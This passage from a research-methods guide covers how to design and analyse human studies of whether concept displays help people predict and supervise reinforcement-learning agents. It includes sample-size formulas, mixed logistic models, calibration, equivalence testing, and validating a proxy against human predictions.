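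Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking at the end whether they did, and recording when they copy or paste text. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers. In a study that is otherwise multiple choice, a written question, such as how the participant decided on an answer, gives the experimenter something to check. Screening out people who finish too quickly is unlikely to catch chatbot users, because the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots tended to take longer than the others.

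Every screening rule also removes some real people. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that matching respondents to voter records made poll estimates less accurate because it removed valid respondents. The experimenter should therefore set the rule in advance and report the results with and without the people it removes.

### How many people to recruit

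The calculation starts with the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose people who only watch the agent predict 60% of its actions correctly, and the concept display would be worth having if it raised this to 70%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

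where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. This gives about 356 answers per group. For a difference between 60% and 65%, it gives about 1,471.

Twenty answers from one person contain less information than single answers from 20 people, because some people are better at the task than others. If m is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person,

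people per group = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs about 52 people per group (356 × 2.9 / 20) to detect the 10-point difference and about 214 to detect the 5-point difference.

A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it means that people's underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The table shows how many people each group needs to detect the 10-point difference under other assumptions:

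| Correlation between a person's answers | 10 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52 | 35 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 52 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 86 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 132 | 120 | 114 |

Doubling the number of questions from 20 to 40 only slightly reduces the number of participants needed, and it tires them more. Adjusting for how well people predicted the agent before they saw the concept display reduces the number further. If those earlier scores explain half of the variation between people, the correlation between one person's answers falls to about 0.05 and the required group size to about 35.

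Experts are too scarce to fill groups of 52, but each expert can work both with and without concepts. Since people can't forget a display they have seen, each expert would have to study two different agents of similar difficulty, one in each condition. Half of the experts would get the concepts for the first agent and half for the second. With 20 questions per condition, fewer than 20 experts could be enough to detect the 10-point difference, assuming that everyone benefits equally from the concepts and that nothing learned from one agent carries over to the other.

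Many studies of explanations for agents are too small to detect modest benefits. *xSRL* (2024) had 30 participants in each study. Even with 30 people in each of two groups, the 20-question design could reliably detect only a true gap of about 13 points or more. In the study of 38 people, most of whom had gaming experience, the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.86 standard deviations for their first hypothesis, which would be about 16 points in the 20-question design. Larger studies are possible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested 3,800 people across four experiments.

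Testing more claims also takes more people. Testing whether the concept display helps more with one agent than with another means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. For a difference of the same size, this takes about twice as many people per group (104 instead of 52) and four groups instead of two, so the total rises from 104 to 416. If the display adds 10 points with one agent and 5 with the other, the study must detect a 5-point difference, which takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point one. A study that makes four main comparisons instead of one, and tests each at a stricter 1.25% level to limit false positives, needs about 74 people per group.

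These figures leave out variation between questions. A display might help a lot with questions about the door but not at all with questions about the key. If its benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average benefit measured on a set of 20 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, however many people answer them. Drawing each person's 20 questions from a pool of 80 would reduce this to about 3 points. The key-and-door agent is an exception because a study can ask about all 24 of its single-concept changes.

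Simulation can include this variation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* fitted a statistical model to answers from a 57-person pilot and used it to simulate datasets with 100 to 500 participants. With 300 participants, the analysis detected the effects of interest more than 80% of the time. The researchers used the pilot to estimate how much answers vary but chose the effect sizes themselves, which is sensible because a small pilot gives a very rough estimate of an effect.

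### A model for the answers

The main analysis should use every answer and take account of who gave it and which question it was for. A logistic model does this by predicting the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(odds) = average + display + earlier score + person + question + (display × question)

"Display" is the effect the study is meant to measure. "Earlier score" adjusts for how well the person predicted the agent before seeing the concepts. "Person" and "question" account for differences in people's ability and in how hard the questions are. The last term lets the benefit of the display differ between questions. The model treats people and questions as samples from larger groups, so its margin of error applies to new people and new questions, not only those in the study.

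*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people understand explanations of a credit-scoring model, including what those explanations leave out. The researchers randomly assigned 320 people to six groups and excluded four who failed attention checks, leaving 51 to 54 in each group. Each person answered ten test questions, without the chatbot, about applicants they hadn't seen before. The analysis included terms for people and for questions, and it let the chatbot's benefit differ between questions that the explanation could answer and questions that it couldn't. But it didn't let the benefit vary between questions within each category, so it may have overstated how confidently the results can be applied to other questions.

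A simpler check is to average each person's answers and compare the groups' averages. This accounts for the correlation between one person's answers, but it treats the question set as fixed. If the two analyses give different results, a few unusual questions may be the cause.

Effects on odds are hard to interpret, so a study should also report its results in percentage points. An increase from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds by 1.56 (2.33 / 1.5). The same multiple raises 90% to only 93.3%. If a display has the first effect for one agent and the second for another, its benefit is equal in odds but three times as large in percentage points for the first agent. A study that compares agents should state beforehand which scale it will use.

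### Chance, controls and confidence

The analysis has to compare the concept group's score with the score expected from guessing, to show whether participants know anything relevant, and with the control group's score, to show whether they learned it from the display. The second comparison has to test the difference between the groups directly. If the concept group scores significantly above the 50% expected from guessing and the control group doesn't, that doesn't by itself show that the display helped, because the two scores could be 56% and 54%.

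*Explanation Navigator* shows why the guessing score has to include every simple strategy. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't provide the information. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored 60%, more than the groups without a chatbot (49.3% and 40.1%, depending on the explanation). The groups with the full chatbot scored 76.0% and 72.0%. They were also more accurate on the questions that the explanations could answer, so they had not merely learned to say that they couldn't tell. But people with the chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which could explain some of the improvement.

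The average can also hide large differences between people. If half of a group has learned the rule and scores 90% while the other half guesses and scores 50%, the average is 70%, but probably nobody scores close to that. Plotting each person's score would show the split. On 20 questions with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, a person has to get at least 15 right before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation, because someone who guesses would do that well only about 2% of the time.

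Confidence needs its own analysis, because people in the goal-identification study were often confident but wrong. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. To measure it, researchers need participants to give their confidence as a percentage, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Participants are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct.

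The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower is better. For example, if three people each get 70% of their answers right, one who always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%, while one who always says 70% scores 0.21. People paid according to this score earn the most on average by stating their true confidence.

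The experimenter should also check whether people are more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, because someone who says 70% for every answer can be perfectly calibrated without having any idea which answers are wrong. This second check works even if people rate their confidence from 1 to 5. It matters for supervision because a person who doubts the predictions they get wrong knows when to look more closely.

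### Showing that a benefit is negligible

A display that produces no significant improvement may still help. To show that the benefit is too small to matter, the experimenter must decide in advance which differences count as negligible, such as those smaller than 5 points in either direction. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out larger differences. At the 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5.

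For example, an interval from −2 to 4 points would show that the difference is negligible. An interval from −4 to 8 would be inconclusive, because it includes both no benefit and a benefit worth having. An interval from 1 to 4 would show a real benefit that is too small to matter.

The study with 52 people per group can't show that a benefit is below 5 points, because even if both groups scored exactly 60%, the interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 6 points. If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 239 people per group. An experimenter who suspects that concepts add nothing to watching the agent should plan for this number from the start.

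### Testing a proxy against people

Researchers could avoid much of this work if a proxy, such as the reward gained from corrections, ranked agents in the same order as people's predictions do. To test this, the experimenter computes the proxy for several agents, measures how well people predict each one, and compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

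The unit of analysis is the agent, not the answer. With five agents, 50 participants per agent and 20 questions per participant, a study would produce 5,000 answers but only five pairs of scores. If the agent with the highest proxy score also has the fewest actions to choose from, people may predict it best for that reason. Collecting more answers about the same agents won't separate the effect of the number of actions from that of whatever the proxy measures.

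With five agents, only a perfect rank correlation between the proxy and people's predictions reaches the 5% level in a two-sided test. Five agents can be ranked in 120 ways, so if the proxy were unrelated to people's predictions, the two rankings would be identical or exactly opposite with probability 2/120, or 1.7%. Swapping two neighbouring agents in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9, and the probability of a result at least that extreme in either direction is 8.3%. With four agents, no correlation reaches the 5% level. The smallest correlation that does is about 0.89 with six agents, 0.74 with eight and 0.65 with ten.

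Errors in the human scores make high correlations harder to achieve. If 52 people per agent answer 20 questions each, each agent's average score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Two agents whose true scores differ by 3 points would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in five. Once each agent has a reasonable number of participants, adding agents is usually more useful than adding people.

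The agents should differ in their concept lists, rules and environments. Copies of one agent trained from different random starts will probably have similar scores on both measures, so they would test the proxy only over a narrow range. The experimenter should use the same error rate and order of correction for every intervention curve. They should also choose one version of the proxy in advance, because trying the total gain, the area under the curve and the gain from the first correction gives three chances of finding a match by luck.

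The human score should be accuracy on a balanced set of concept-change questions, preferably measured on different people for each agent. The experimenter could also rank agents by how much the concept display improves people's accuracy compared with watching the agent alone. This measures something different, because people may easily predict an agent with an obvious routine without any display.

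### Reading intervention gain and human prediction together

A study with too few agents to validate a proxy can still compare human prediction and intervention gain for one agent. Human prediction counts as high if people's accuracy on concept-change questions is clearly above both the guessing score and the score of people who only watched the agent. The cut-off for a high intervention gain is more arbitrary, so the experimenter should fix it beforehand.

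| Intervention gain | Human prediction | Likely interpretation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent relies on its concepts, and these people have learned how | Questions about unusual habits, to rule out common sense |
| High | Low | The agent relies on its concepts, but people can't follow the rule or the display | Predictions with the complete rule on the screen |
| Low | High | The rule may be simple, or the agent may have made few errors to correct | Concept errors before correction, and how often concept changes alter the action |
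| Low | Low | The agent may depend on information that isn't in the concepts, or the study may have failed | The rounding test for leakage, then the practice questions |

The parity agent from the earlier example would probably have a high gain and low human prediction accuracy. If people still mispredict its actions when shown its rule, a better display is unlikely to help, and the agent needs a simpler rule. Even with its current rule, the agent could be useful to someone who only has to correct its concepts, not predict its actions.

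Researchers can easily mistake a low gain for a failure of the agent when people predict its behaviour accurately. The copying agent has the lowest total gain of the three example agents, although it is the easiest to predict. A real agent whose concepts are almost always right would have an even lower gain. But an agent that ignores its concepts also has a low gain, and people may learn that changing the concepts makes no difference. They would then predict the agent correctly, and would be right to conclude that its concepts don't explain its behaviour.
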